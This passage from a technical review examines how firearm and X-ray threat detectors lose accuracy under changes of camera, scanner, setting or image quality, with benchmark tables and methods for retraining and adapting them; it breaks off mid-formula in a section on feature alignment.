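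The detectors kept about 60% of their average score on the staged crimes, 53% on the mock attack and only 15% on the real crimes. The two staged collections together have almost four times as many images as the real-crime collection, so a shortage of training images does not explain the drop. AP does not convert directly into a detection rate, because a score of 8 could come from a detector that finds 8% of the guns with no false detections or from one that finds 40% with four false detections for every correct one.

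The small size of the guns in the real-crime footage explains only part of the drop, because the detectors also detected people less accurately, and people measure 79 pixels on average. AP for people averaged 88.4 after training on the real footage and 34.4 after training on the staged collections, even though the starting weights had been trained on COCO photographs, which include many people. The loss varied widely between designs, with Deformable DETR still scoring 64.4 for people and the standard Faster R-CNN scoring 16.0.

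On the mock attack, by contrast, detectors trained elsewhere scored slightly higher at detecting people (86.4 on average) than detectors trained on the same three cameras (82.3). A new setting therefore does not always lower a detector's score, at least for large and common objects.

Some of the measured losses may be exaggerated. The tests within a collection used only the held-out images, while the tests across collections used every image, so the scores come from different sets of images. In addition, the real-crime images are frames taken twice a second from 74 videos. If neighbouring frames were in both the training and test sets, the detectors were trained on near-copies of the test images, and their scores within the collection are too high. Either problem could account for a gap of four points, but probably not for a fall from 52.1 to 8.0.

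Comparisons between the columns are even weaker, because AP depends on how many images contain a gun. Two-thirds of the mock-attack images contain no handgun. Shotguns are not labeled, so a detector loses points for marking one, even though a guard would want the alarm.

### Whether earlier gun training gives a head start

Yellapragada and colleagues fine-tuned the cross-collection detectors on the third collection, then compared them with detectors pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned only on that collection.

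On the real-crime footage, earlier gun training made things worse. Four of the five detectors scored between 3.7 and 11.2 points lower than their counterparts that started from COCO, and the fifth, with the ConvNeXt-T extractor, scored 56.7 either way. On the staged crimes four of the five gained, but none by more than 1.2 points. On the mock attack three gained and two lost, and the average did not change. (The paper's text counts two gains there, but its figures show three.)

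The researchers suggest that the two staged collections were too small to be useful preparation for the real footage. Training on clear, staged images may also have pushed the weights away from features that help with blurred ones. The paper gives a single score for each case, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the losses of around ten points for two detectors are less likely to be. An owner who plans to retrain an entrance detector for a square should also try starting from a general-purpose model, because the detector already trained on guns may be the worse starting point.

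### Bags in three X-ray scanners

Camera collections differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference made a detector less accurate. X-ray benchmarks can help narrow down the cause. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced EDS, a collection of 14,219 images from three scanners, with 31,654 marked objects in ten categories. The researchers packed the bags themselves with everyday items such as bottles, umbrellas, laptops, knives and scissors. The categories and labelling rules are the same for all three scanners. A tester trains a detector on images from one scanner and tests it on images from another, which gives six combinations.

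*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* tested ten detectors on all six. The scores below are mAP at the 0.5 overlap cut-off. YOLOv8 is the fast design that Dumitru and Spînu also used. Co-DETR, which is larger and slower, came first in every combination.

| Training scanner → test scanner | Mean of ten detectors | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
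| 2 → 1 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 57.2 |
| 1 → 3 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| 3 → 1 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 69.2 |
| 2 → 3 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| 3 → 2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 70.1 |

Each of the ten detectors gets its two lowest scores when it is trained on scanner 1 and tested on scanner 2, or the reverse. Object size may explain this, because these two scanners differ most in the share of objects that are large in the image (more than 96 × 96 pixels in area). By the evaluation's count, that share is about 73% for scanner 1, 54% for scanner 3 and 29% for scanner 2. Three scanners are too few to confirm this explanation, and the machines also differ in colour and texture, but it fits the importance of object size in camera footage.

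The evaluation gives no scores for training and testing on the same scanner, so the size of the loss is unknown. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) provides indirect evidence that the change of scanner causes part of it. The unchanged Faster R-CNN averaged 40.2 over the six combinations, and a version adapted with unlabelled images from the new scanner averaged 56.4.

An average over ten categories can also hide a low score in the category that matters most to a guard. Heidari and colleagues list scores by category for an unadapted detector, from 87.4 for laptops down to 16.5 for knives. Those ten scores average 49.6, not 40.2, so they probably come from a different training run. In the ten-detector evaluation, too, laptops were among the easiest objects in EDS to detect and knives among the hardest. Some of the difficulty may come from knives being thin and looking different from every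 angle, rather than from the change of scanner.

### Changing one condition at a time

Another way to separate causes is to alter the test images artificially. In *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, Corral-Sanz and colleagues (2024) trained a YOLOv5 detector on 4,132 mostly good-quality pictures of handguns and long guns. They then tested it on 892 other pictures, which contained 1,024 firearms, first without changes and then with one distortion at a time. The alarm threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout.

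| Change to the test images | Firearms found | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 848 | 73 |
| Strongest blur | 792 | 58 |
| Half resolution, smoothly enlarged | 774 | 53 |
| One black patch over 30% of the image | 760 | 240 |
| 1% of pixels turned black or white | 576 | 56 |
| Strongest darkening | 568 | 63 |
| Half resolution, enlarged in blocks | 485 | 43 |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 157 | 22 |

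In every case except the black patch, false detections fell along with correct ones. An owner who monitored only false alarms after a move would see fewer of them and might conclude that the detector was working well, when it was missing most of the guns.

The two rows for half resolution differ only in how the researchers enlarged the images. They halved each image's height and width, then enlarged it to its original size. The detector found 485 firearms when they enlarged the images by copying the nearest pixel, which made them blocky, and 774 when they blended neighbouring pixels, which made them smoother. A video recorder or network link that rescales images could make the same difference, even with the same camera and model.

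This test is also milder than a real increase in distance, because the enlarged gun only loses detail, while a gun twice as far away would also look smaller in the picture.

Noise lowered the detection rate more for handguns than for long guns. With 1% of pixels corrupted, the rate fell from 74% to 41% for handguns and from 92% to 72% for long guns. With 5% corrupted, the detector found one handgun in 20 and one long gun in four.

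The numbers do not apply directly to a camera at dusk. Noise in low light usually changes most pixels a little, while this test changed a few pixels completely. In *COCO-O*, a benchmark of natural shifts for object detectors, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) object more generally that nobody knows how well simulated corruptions approximate real conditions. The test also applied one distortion at a time, although darkness, noise and motion blur tend to occur together. Because every test picture contained a firearm, the false detections cannot be used to estimate how often the detector would raise an alarm over harmless passers-by.

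In CCTV-Gun, Yellapragada and colleagues marked the test images that show real examples of some of these conditions. Detectors trained on real-crime footage averaged an AP of 31.0 on 34 real-crime images with partly hidden handguns, compared with 52.1 on all the test images. On the staged crimes, the average fell from 88.7 to 76.7 for 17 images with motion blur and to 70.2 for 29 images with look-alikes such as phones. The groups are small, but the results suggest that real motion blur may do more harm than the artificial blur did, and that look-alikes, which cannot be simulated by distorting a picture of a gun, do at least as much.

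Corral-Sanz and colleagues also ran their unchanged detector on 100 undistorted pictures from another collection, which shows people carrying firearms in varied scenes. It found 76% of the 54 handguns, about the same share as before, but only 38% of the 50 long guns, down from 92%. The 95% confidence interval for long guns is wide because there were so few, from about 26% to 52%, but even its upper end is far below the original rate.

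The researchers attribute the poorer results on the new pictures mainly to darker backgrounds. Their own darkening test casts doubt on this, because the strongest darkening cut the detection rate by about a third for both kinds of firearm, so darkness alone should have hurt handguns too. Another possible explanation is the source of the training pictures. The handguns came from a research collection, while the long guns came from web image searches and stock-photo sites. The detector may have learned to recognise rifles as they appear in stock photographs, much as the Android malware detector described earlier learned to recognise an app store.

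### Transfer between general-purpose collections

Outside security, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar, larger test in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained the same Faster R-CNN design separately on four image collections and tested each model on all four. The collections were COCO and Objects365, which contain varied everyday scenes, and Cityscapes and BDD100K, which contain views from cars. They counted only categories shared by the training and test collections, so that differences in category lists would not distort the scores.

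On the stricter mAP, models scored an average of 31.9 when tested on the collection they were trained on. The 12 scores from tests on other collections averaged 12.5 and ranged from 1.5 to 28.6.

Results often differed greatly when the training and test collections were swapped. Between the two driving collections, the score was 27.5 one way and 2.5 the other, although all eight Cityscapes categories also appear in BDD100K. It is unclear which direction scored higher, because the paper's text and the header of its main results table assign the training and test roles in opposite ways. One might expect it to be the model trained on BDD100K, whose images include night, rain and snow and are more varied than those in Cityscapes. Whichever direction scored higher, the gap suggests that a successful move from an open square to an entrance would be poor evidence that the reverse move will work.

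Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the loss comes from differences in category names. They replaced each predicted category with the one in the test collection whose name was closest in meaning, so that a correct box with a slightly different label would count. In the main results, this raised the cross-collection scores by only 1.2 to 3.6 points, and they conclude that visual differences dominate in the hardest cases. However, a second table lists gains of 15 and 25 points for particular pairs, which does not fit the main results. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is uncertain how much of the loss comes from visual differences and how much from naming.

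### Whether old scores predict new ones

A buyer choosing between two detectors usually has only their scores from the old setting. Both scores will fall in the new setting, but the old ones are still useful if the better detector stays better. When the old and new scores of many models lie close to a straight line on a graph, researchers call this "accuracy on the line". The buyer then needs labelled data from the new setting only to locate the line, and can use the line to get a fair estimate of a model's new score from its old one.

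Kendall's rank correlation is a common measure of whether models keep their order in a new setting. It is the share of model pairs whose order stays the same minus the share whose order flips. A value of 1 means that the order never changes, 0 means that the old scores predict the order no better than chance, and 0.6 means that the model with the better old score is still better in 80% of pairs. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) calculates it for 3,000 image classifier designs on eight shifted test collections, and separately for the individual types of shift within some of them. The separate results are useful because a ranking that holds under one type of shift may not hold under another.

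The CCTV-Gun scores allow a rough version of the same check. Suppose a buyer ranks the five detectors by their average score on two collections, with each score measured after training on that same collection, and uses the ranking to predict their order on the third. The ranking gets eight of ten pairs right for the mock attack, four of ten for the staged crimes, and three of nine for the real crimes, where one pair tied. Deformable DETR causes most of the errors. It scored lowest of the five on the mock attack and second lowest on the real crimes, but came first on the staged crimes after training on the other two collections.

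Five detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, and the old scores come from models trained on each collection separately, not on both together. Still, the ranking failed in the move from staged footage to real crimes, where a buyer would most need it.

The ranking of X-ray detectors can also change when the scanner does. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* tested ten designs on EDS, where the scanner changed between training and testing, and on five collections without a deliberate change of scanner. YOLOv8 beat Co-DETR on the stricter mAP on two of those five, SIXray (79.4 to 73.5) and HiXray (56.4 to 53.1). On EDS, Co-DETR beat YOLOv8 by 45.0 to 38.6.

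Unlabelled footage from the new setting can sometimes help rank detectors. One method treats more frequent agreement among several models on the same new images as a sign of higher accuracy. In theory, the models must be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict performance under shift, found that the method worked on two shifted image collections even though the models were poorly calibrated there. The rank correlation between predicted and true performance was 0.926 on one collection and 0.979 on the other, where calibration was worse.

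These were image classifiers, so the findings may not hold for detectors that draw boxes around small guns. A correct ranking also does not show how good the best model is. On the real-crime footage, a buyer with a perfect ranking would still have chosen a detector with an AP of 11.7.

### Training on more settings

If one training setting is too narrow, a detector can be trained on several. Researchers in domain generalisation try to get models to learn features that hold across all their training settings, hoping these will also hold in a new one. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that most tests of these methods use predefined splits of a benchmark, which may understate the differences between datasets that separate teams collected for separate purposes. Mao and colleagues similarly argue that tests confined to one type of scene, such as roads, give a biased picture of robustness.

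CCTV-Gun gives only weak evidence on whether more varied training helps a detector in a new setting. Its cross-collection detectors all trained on two collections and were not compared with detectors trained on one, so the benefit of the second collection is unknown. The weakest result did come from the least varied training, on the staged crimes and the mock attack, which together have 44 backgrounds. The other two pairs of collections have 79 and 117. But that result came from the test on real crimes, which also had the smallest guns and the poorest images, and three results are too few to separate these explanations. The collapse on real crimes does show that two collections are not enough when both are staged and clearer than the footage in which the detector has to work.

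Pretraining on a huge general collection is another way to add variety, because the model starts with features learned from many scenes. In the scanner evaluation, Co-DETR used a feature extractor pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a very large collection of general photographs. It handled the change of scanner best and averaged 65.3. However, DINO used the same pretrained extractor and averaged 56.0, barely above the 54.7 of YOLOv8, which was pretrained on the smaller COCO dataset.

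Most of Co-DETR's advantage must therefore come from something other than the pretrained extractor, such as its training scheme, which adds prediction layers during training and discards them afterwards. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* says that transformers, the type of network Co-DETR uses, handle such shifts better. DINO is also a transformer, and its modest score does not support such a general claim.

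Despite its advantage, Co-DETR was much slower than YOLOv8. On the same graphics card, Co-DETR took 187 milliseconds per image and YOLOv8 took 7.5. At those speeds, YOLOv8 can process about 133 images a second, but Co-DETR can process only about five, too few to keep up with one camera at ten frames a second.

### Separating indoors from outdoors

None of these tests directly measures the effect of moving a detector from an entrance to a square. Moving from the mock attack and the staged crimes to the real ones changes the resolution, the size of the guns, people's behaviour and the team that drew the boxes, as well as the place. EDS keeps the categories and labelling rules constant, but it tests a change of machine. The distortion tests vary one condition and omit the other features of a square, such as crowds and umbrellas.

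The nearest evidence is second-hand. The review *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance* reports that a detection method called DaCoLT improved accuracy in general, but that its accuracy "decreased dramatically for outdoor images". The review gives no figure for the drop. Its numbers also need some care because one passage reports a precision "above 199%", presumably a misprint.

A better-controlled test would film the same actors with the same weapons and harmless objects, both indoors and outdoors, using the same model of camera and the same range of distances. One team would label all the footage by the same rules. The tester would train one detector on indoor footage and another on outdoor footage, then run both on held-out indoor and outdoor scenes. The difference between their results on the outdoor scenes would show how much performance is lost by training indoors instead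 of outdoors. Repeating the test with outdoor distances increased to those of a real square would show how much of the total loss comes from distance.

The staged-crime collection in CCTV-Gun could support a rough version of this test now, because its 250 videos include both indoor and outdoor scenes. Yellapragada and colleagues report only combined scores, but someone could sort the scenes, retrain the detectors on the indoor ones and test them on the outdoor ones. The margin of error would be wide because the 2,857 images show only 41 backgrounds. Frames that share a background are so alike that adding more of them would do little to show how a detector would perform in another square.

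## Experiments on retraining with labelled examples from the new setting

When a detector performs badly in a new setting, the usual remedy is to label examples from that setting and continue training on them. In the CCTV-Gun benchmark, none of the five unchanged handgun detectors scored above 11.7 on footage of real crimes, but one reached 56.7 after fine-tuning on part of that footage. The gain depends on how the detector is fine-tuned, how many examples are labelled, and how closely those examples resemble the threats the detector has to find.

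### The steps of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained model. The training program runs the model on a small batch of labelled images, measures the error, calculates how each weight contributed to it, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. After many passes through the images, the engineer keeps the version that does best on a separate set of labelled images, called the validation set.

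Large weight updates during retraining can destroy useful features that the model learned earlier. Engineers therefore often freeze the early layers, which hold the most general features, or give them a lower learning rate. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses initial learning rates of 0.0001 for the detection layers and 0.00002 for the layers that extract features from images and text, and halves both whenever the validation score stops improving.

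Many engineers also mix old examples with the new ones, because training on new ones alone can make a detector worse at handling the old setting. In *Transfer Learning for Generalized Safety Risk Detection in Industrial Video Operations*, Radrigan, Godoy and Morales (2025) retrained a detector of dangerous forklift driving on all the footage from its first site plus 5% to 50% of the footage from each new site.

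Finally, the engineer has to reset the alarm threshold, because the retrained model gives different scores. This takes examples from the new setting that the model did not train on, since it tends to score its training images more accurately than new ones. Harmless examples are easy to collect, so the engineer can pick a threshold on one group of passers-by and check it on another. If none of 3,000 independent harmless passers-by in the second group triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The engineer then uses labelled threats to measure the detection rate at that threshold.

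### Which layers to train

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared three ways of fine-tuning image classifiers: training all the layers, training only the last layer, and training the last layer first and then all of them. They tested each classifier on new images from the setting that supplied the labels and on images from other settings. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

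| Layers trained | Setting that supplied the labels | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

If an owner fine-tunes a detector on footage from a square, the middle column corresponds to the square as filmed, and the right-hand column to whatever the footage left out, such as the same square in winter. Results in the right-hand column can differ greatly between training methods. Classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings scored 55.5% after full fine-tuning and 80.7% when the last layer was trained first. Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on only two of the ten tests in other settings, and both of those used test images from attempts to replicate the original collection.

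A small example shows how full fine-tuning distorts features. Suppose a model combines two visual cues, x₁ and x₂, into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its last layer multiplies that feature by v. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the correct output for the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The feature is already right for the task, so the model only has to learn to set v to 2. Suppose also that x₂ appears only at night and all the labelled footage was shot by day, so x₂ is 0 in all of it.

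Training only the last layer gives v = 2, which is right by day and by night. If v starts at 0 and all the weights can move, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² and b₁² rise by equal amounts, so training ends with b₁ at about 1.60 and v at about 1.25. The weight b₂ never moves, because its input is always 0. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is perfect on the labelled footage but gives the night cue less than two-thirds of the correct weight. Training the last layer first avoids this problem, because the error is already zero when the other weights are allowed to move.

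Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers, and show that neither a tiny learning rate nor stopping early prevents the distortion. In their experiments, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% in the other settings, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training, even when they used test images from those settings to choose the best stopping point.

The result depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning did better in both kinds of setting. The result also depends on the last layer starting from random or zero weights. A weapon detector that keeps its existing last layer should therefore suffer less distortion than a general-purpose model, which needs a new one.

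The models in these experiments were classifiers, and the benefit may be smaller for detectors that draw boxes. Yu and colleagues froze the encoder, which prepares the image features for the last layers, then unfroze everything when the learning rate first dropped. With one labelled example per class, this gave an average mAP of 33.3 on one benchmark, compared with 30.8 when everything was trained from the start. It made no difference with ten examples per class.

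### How many labels are enough

*Adaptive ATR Model Training* (Vaillant, 2018), a presentation from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives an early estimate of how many labelled examples are needed to retrain a threat detector. Vaillant fine-tuned a YOLOv2 detector, pretrained on everyday photographs, on X-ray images of handguns, throwing stars, razor blades and other objects, using between 30 and about 700 examples. Performance was reasonable with 60 examples, and the benefit of adding more shrank at around 200 to 400.

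Vaillant also tested whether annotators could save time by listing the threats in each image instead of drawing boxes around them. A model trained on 400 images with such lists detected 90% of threats, the same share as a detector trained on 100 images with boxes. The comparison used false-alarm rates of 1% and 3%, but only 100 of the test images were harmless. A 1% rate is therefore a single false alarm, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%.

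Newer models need fewer examples to start improving. Yu and colleagues took a large pretrained detector that can look for an object given only its name, and fine-tuned it on one, five or ten labelled examples per class. The scores below are mAP averaged over overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Images | No examples | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects in close-up | 7.3 | 49.1 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
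| Clip art | 48.8 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Aerial views | 5.3 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| Fish | 42.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Factory defects | 1.2 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| Other underwater life | 20.0 | 22.1 | 27.5 | 32.3 |
| Mean | 20.8 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

On average, the first example produced about half of the total gain, and five examples produced almost 90%. But ten examples were far from enough for factory defects, which look unlike anything in ordinary photographs. The same was true of medical images in a larger benchmark, where ten examples per class raised the score from 2.1 to only 25.8.

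Extra labels did not improve the score on a pistol collection in another of the benchmarks, which was 73.3 with one example, 71.9 with three, 70.3 with five and 71.6 with ten. The detector had probably already learned what pistols look like from its pretraining photographs, so a few more didn't help. Results for small, blurred guns in surveillance footage may be closer to those for the factory defects.

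Training on a handful of examples also leaves a detector prone to false detections. Yu and colleagues mixed the test images from five of the collections, so the insect detector, for example, also had to process clip art and factory defects. Their best method's average score fell from 33.4 to 25.7 with one training example per class and from 48.2 to 40.3 with ten. The collections share no object categories, so the added images could lower the score only through false detections. An owner should therefore include plenty of harmless footage from the new setting, particularly of objects that people might mistake for weapons.

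The forklift study used far more data because it had to recognise actions in video. Radrigan and colleagues first trained their model at a test site with pallets, a ramp and three cameras. They measured performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which runs from 0 to 1. When the model only had to tell risky driving from normal driving, its F1 score was 0.96 at the test site and 0.61 on phone videos of outdoor training sessions. The scores of two commercial systems also fell, from 0.94 to 0.63 and from 0.96 to 0.54.

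Retraining on half of the new footage brought F1 for risky events back to 0.95. The researchers conclude that 10% to 25% of the new footage is enough, which they give as 2.5 to 25 minutes of video per activity. In their abstract, however, they give the same range of minutes for 5% to 50% of the footage. Based on their averages, 10% to 25% would be about 5 to 13 minutes per activity, or roughly 4,700 to 11,700 frames at their 15 frames a second.

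Even that range looks optimistic for the harder task of naming each activity. With 10% of the new footage, F1 for moving high, unbalanced loads was 0.73. It took 35% to match the 0.93 achieved at the original site. One of the two commercial systems improved only slightly with the same retraining, so the amount of footage required also depends on the model.

Some of these gains are better described as generalisation than as adaptation, because after the first round of retraining the researchers tested each model only on a scenario that had supplied none of its training footage. In the last scenario, F1 was 0.80 for the model trained only at the test site and 0.97 for one also trained on half of the footage from the scenarios in between. This supports training on several sites before a move, an approach CCTV-Gun could not test properly.

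None of these numbers of examples applies directly to a weapon detector in a public square. A good mAP after retraining on five examples does not guarantee an acceptable detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and thousands of video frames may show only a few different people and places.

### Having a large model label the rest

Collecting footage is cheap and labelling it is expensive, so an owner may end up with a few hundred labelled images and thousands of unlabelled ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt, Label, Distill*, use a large model to label the rest. They proceed in three steps:

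1. They fine-tune SAM 3, a large model that finds objects from a text description, on the labelled images. They freeze its image and language layers and train only its detection layers and class descriptions.
2. They run the adapted model on the unlabelled images and keep every box with a confidence of at least 0.25.
3. They train a small detector, YOLOv11, on the human and machine labels together, giving more weight to machine labels with higher confidence. Boxes below 0.5 get a weight of zero, so the small detector learns neither that the area contains an object nor that it is background.

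The owner then installs only the small detector. On the same portable computer, it processed 188 images a second and SAM 3 processed 2.9.

The researchers tested this in six domains. They labelled 5% of the training images, or more where necessary to get at least ten examples of every class. The scores are mAP averaged over overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. The last three columns are for the medium-sized YOLOv11.

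| Domain | Adapted SAM 3 | Small detector, 5% labels only | With SAM 3's labels added | With human labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage sorting | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Industrial (Fruitjes) | 64.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| Floating waste | 41.1 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| Drone views | 27.1 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Medical X-rays | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Pigs | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 72.6 |

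For garbage, machine labels closed almost 90% of the gap between labelling 5% of the data by hand and labelling all of it. For pigs they closed 8%, and for medical X-rays they made the detector worse. In the four domains where the labelling model, an adapted SAM 3, beat the small detector trained on the same 5%, its labels improved the detector by at least 3.6 points, but they did harm where SAM 3 was clearly worse. An owner can compare the two models on a few held-out labelled images before using any machine labels.

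Adapting SAM 3 before using its labels is essential. In the garbage domain, the smallest version of YOLOv11 scored 32.7 with extra labels from SAM 3 before adaptation and 48.9 with labels from the adapted SAM 3. It scored 37.9 when the extra labels came from a detector trained on the labelled images. Weighting the labels by confidence added 1.4 points. Giving uncertain boxes a weight of zero added only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

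Of the six, the drone images are the most like images from a camera on a mast, because their objects are small. On these images, SAM 3 adapted with 5% of the labels scored higher than the small detector trained with all of them. SAM 3 worked at a higher image resolution, which may explain part of its advantage.

Machine labelling is particularly risky for threat detectors because if the large model misses a gun, that part of the image counts as background, and the small detector is trained to treat similar guns as harmless. The zero weights prevent this only for objects that the large model has at least tentatively marked. People should therefore check every image known to contain a weapon and leave the large model to label the harmless images, which are the majority.

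### When the definition of a threat changes

The cases so far involve a new setting with the same definition of a threat. In baggage screening, that definition may change even when the airport and scanner stay the same, for instance when intelligence reports describe a new homemade explosive. This is called concept shift, and it may leave old images with the wrong labels.

*Adaptive Target Recognition* (Manerikar, Prakash and Kak, 2018) describes a design from Purdue University for three-dimensional X-ray scans of bags that limits how much retraining is required when the definition of a threat changes. The first stage divides the scan into objects and keeps any whose density could belong to a threat under any expected definition. The second stage decides which of these objects meet the current definition, and it is the only stage that changes.

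The researchers used density units on a scale where air is about 0 and water about 1,000. The first stage accepts everything from 380 to 2,470. The targets in their 188 scans were harmless stand-ins for explosives, with densities of 1,050–1,215 for saline, 1,170–1,290 for rubber and 1,530–1,715 for clay. (A note under the results swaps the ranges for rubber and clay.)

A change in minimum mass requires only a new cut-off. For a change in density or thickness, the researchers retrain the second stage, a set of 50 decision trees that uses a histogram of each object's densities and three measures of its thickness. They give each training example a weight according to how well it fits the new definition. If the definition covers sheets from 6.5 to 10 mm thick, examples from 6.85 to 9.65 mm get a weight of 1. Below that range, the weight for thickness t is

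w = exp(−((t − 6.85)/σ)²)

and it falls in the same way above 9.65 mm. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the weight would rise with distance.) With σ = 1 mm, a 6 mm sheet gets a weight of about 0.49. The full weight is the product of the weights for mass, density and thickness. A cut-off, such as 0.8, determines which examples count as threats in training. The researchers then search for the combination of σ and cut-off that comes closest to the required detection and false-alarm rates.

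The requirement for each of nine definitions was 90% detection and 10% false alarms. The table compares the first stage alone with both stages together, in percent.

| Definition | Detection, first stage | Detection, both stages | False alarms, first stage | False alarms, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | 91 | 90 | 53 | 12 |
| Rubber | 87 | 85 | 62 | 13 |
| Clay | 83 | 84 | 66 | 13 |
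| Over 400 g | 86 | 83 | 69 | 12 |
| Over 300 g | 88 | 86 | 66 | 17 |
| Over 100 g | 86 | 82 | 64 | 15 |
| Thicker than 10 mm | 89 | 85 | 65 | 7 |
| 6.5–10 mm thick | 86 | 83 | 63 | 9 |
| Up to 6.5 mm thick | 86 | 83 | 62 | 9 |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms and lowered the detection rate only slightly, but the system did not meet both requirements for any definition, mainly because of the first stage. The overall detection rate is the product of the two stages' rates. For eight of the nine definitions, the first stage missed more than 10% of the targets, so even a perfect second stage could not have brought the overall rate to 90%. The figures also contain some error, because the row for clay has the detection rate rising from 83% to 84% after the second stage, and a filter cannot raise it.

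A camera system could use a similar design, with a fixed first stage that finds any object in a person's hand and a second stage that decides whether the site's rules ban it. If the site later banned metal rods, the owner would retrain only the second stage. The design would help less with a move from an entrance to a square, because the first stage would fail to find smaller and more distant objects.

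The Purdue system came out of a programme at Northeastern University, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Crawford, Martz and Castanon (2018), in *Adaptive Automated Threat Recognition (AATR)*, set the goal of installing a new detector on the same day someone identifies a new threat. The system would read the threat definition from a file. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) also treats the definition as an extra input to the detector.

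The programme measured adaptability by changing one part of the definition at a time and checking the detection and false-alarm rates after each change:

- The required balance of errors, from 70% detection with 2% false alarms to 95% detection with 20%.
- The list of target materials. Clay, for example, could change from a target to a harmless object that the detector must ignore.
- The importance of each material, such as a required detection rate of 90% for saline but only 20% for clay.
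- The minimum mass or sheet thickness.
- The presence of materials that were missing from the training data.

For mass and thickness, Crawford and colleagues also required a separate detection rate for the newly included objects. Suppose 90 targets weigh more than 400 g and lowering the limit to 300 g adds 10 more. A detector that finds 86 of the original 90 and none of the new ones has an overall detection rate of 86%, even though it has not adapted to the new limit. The Purdue tables give only overall rates, so readers cannot tell whether this happened there.

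The test of unfamiliar materials was the most demanding. Developers trained their detectors on the 188 scans with saline, rubber and clay, and the organisers kept back 101 scans with four other materials, whose densities all fell outside the ranges for the first three. Manerikar and colleagues report results only for the materials in the 188 scans. Their retraining method needs examples of the target material, which may not be available for a new threat.

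### Too few real threats to learn from

None of these retraining experiments used real attacks in the new setting. The baggage researchers used saline, rubber and clay, and the forklift model was first trained at a purpose-built test site. An owner would have little choice, because real examples are rare. At the 2024 rate of firearm discoveries at US airport checkpoints, about 8 million people would have to pass through for an owner to collect 60 real examples, and about 54 million for 400.

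Staged examples can fill part of the gap if the owner films them in the new setting, with its own cameras and at its real distances. They capture the light, the viewing angle and the size of a gun in the image, but not necessarily how a real attacker hides, draws or carries a weapon. In CCTV-Gun, handgun detectors trained on staged scenes almost completely failed on footage of real crimes, although differences in cameras and image quality also contributed.

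Staged footage can also teach the model a false shortcut. If the only armed people in the new footage are six actors filmed on one afternoon, the model may learn to recognise their clothes or the weather. The owner can reduce this risk by also filming the same actors with phones, umbrellas and tools, and by reserving some actors, weapons and days for testing only.

Synthetic images are easier to obtain than real ones, but the evidence for them is mixed. Radrigan and colleagues rotated their training images, added noise, changed the brightness and pasted risky objects into new arrangements, but their model's F1 still fell to 0.61 in the new scenario. Yu and colleagues compared their method, which uses only simple image changes, with one that generates new training images for the same pretrained detector. With ten real examples per class, the method using generated images scored higher on clip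 art (61.1 to 59.6) and lower on factory defects (26.3 to 28.4). The methods also differ in other ways, but the results suggest that generated images help most with common objects, which image generators can draw well.

Staged threats also limit what a test can show after retraining. If a detector finds 57 of 60 staged weapons, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 86% to 99%. That interval assumes the 60 trials are independent, and it applies only to weapons, people and behaviour like those in the staged scenes.

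## Experiments on adapting without labelled examples

A camera in a square records hundreds of thousands of frames a day, and nobody will label more than a tiny fraction of them. Researchers have three main ways to adapt a detector using the unlabelled frames. Feature alignment and self-training happen before the detector is deployed and produce a fixed model. Test-time adaptation keeps changing the model while the detector is in use.

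### Feature alignment

Feature alignment adds a second network, D, to the training. At each step, the training program runs the detector on a mixture of labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. D receives the detector's internal features for each image, θ(x), and estimates the probability that the image came from the new setting. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, write D's error as

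L = −(1/B) Σ [yᵢ log D(θ(xᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − D(θ(xᵢ)))]

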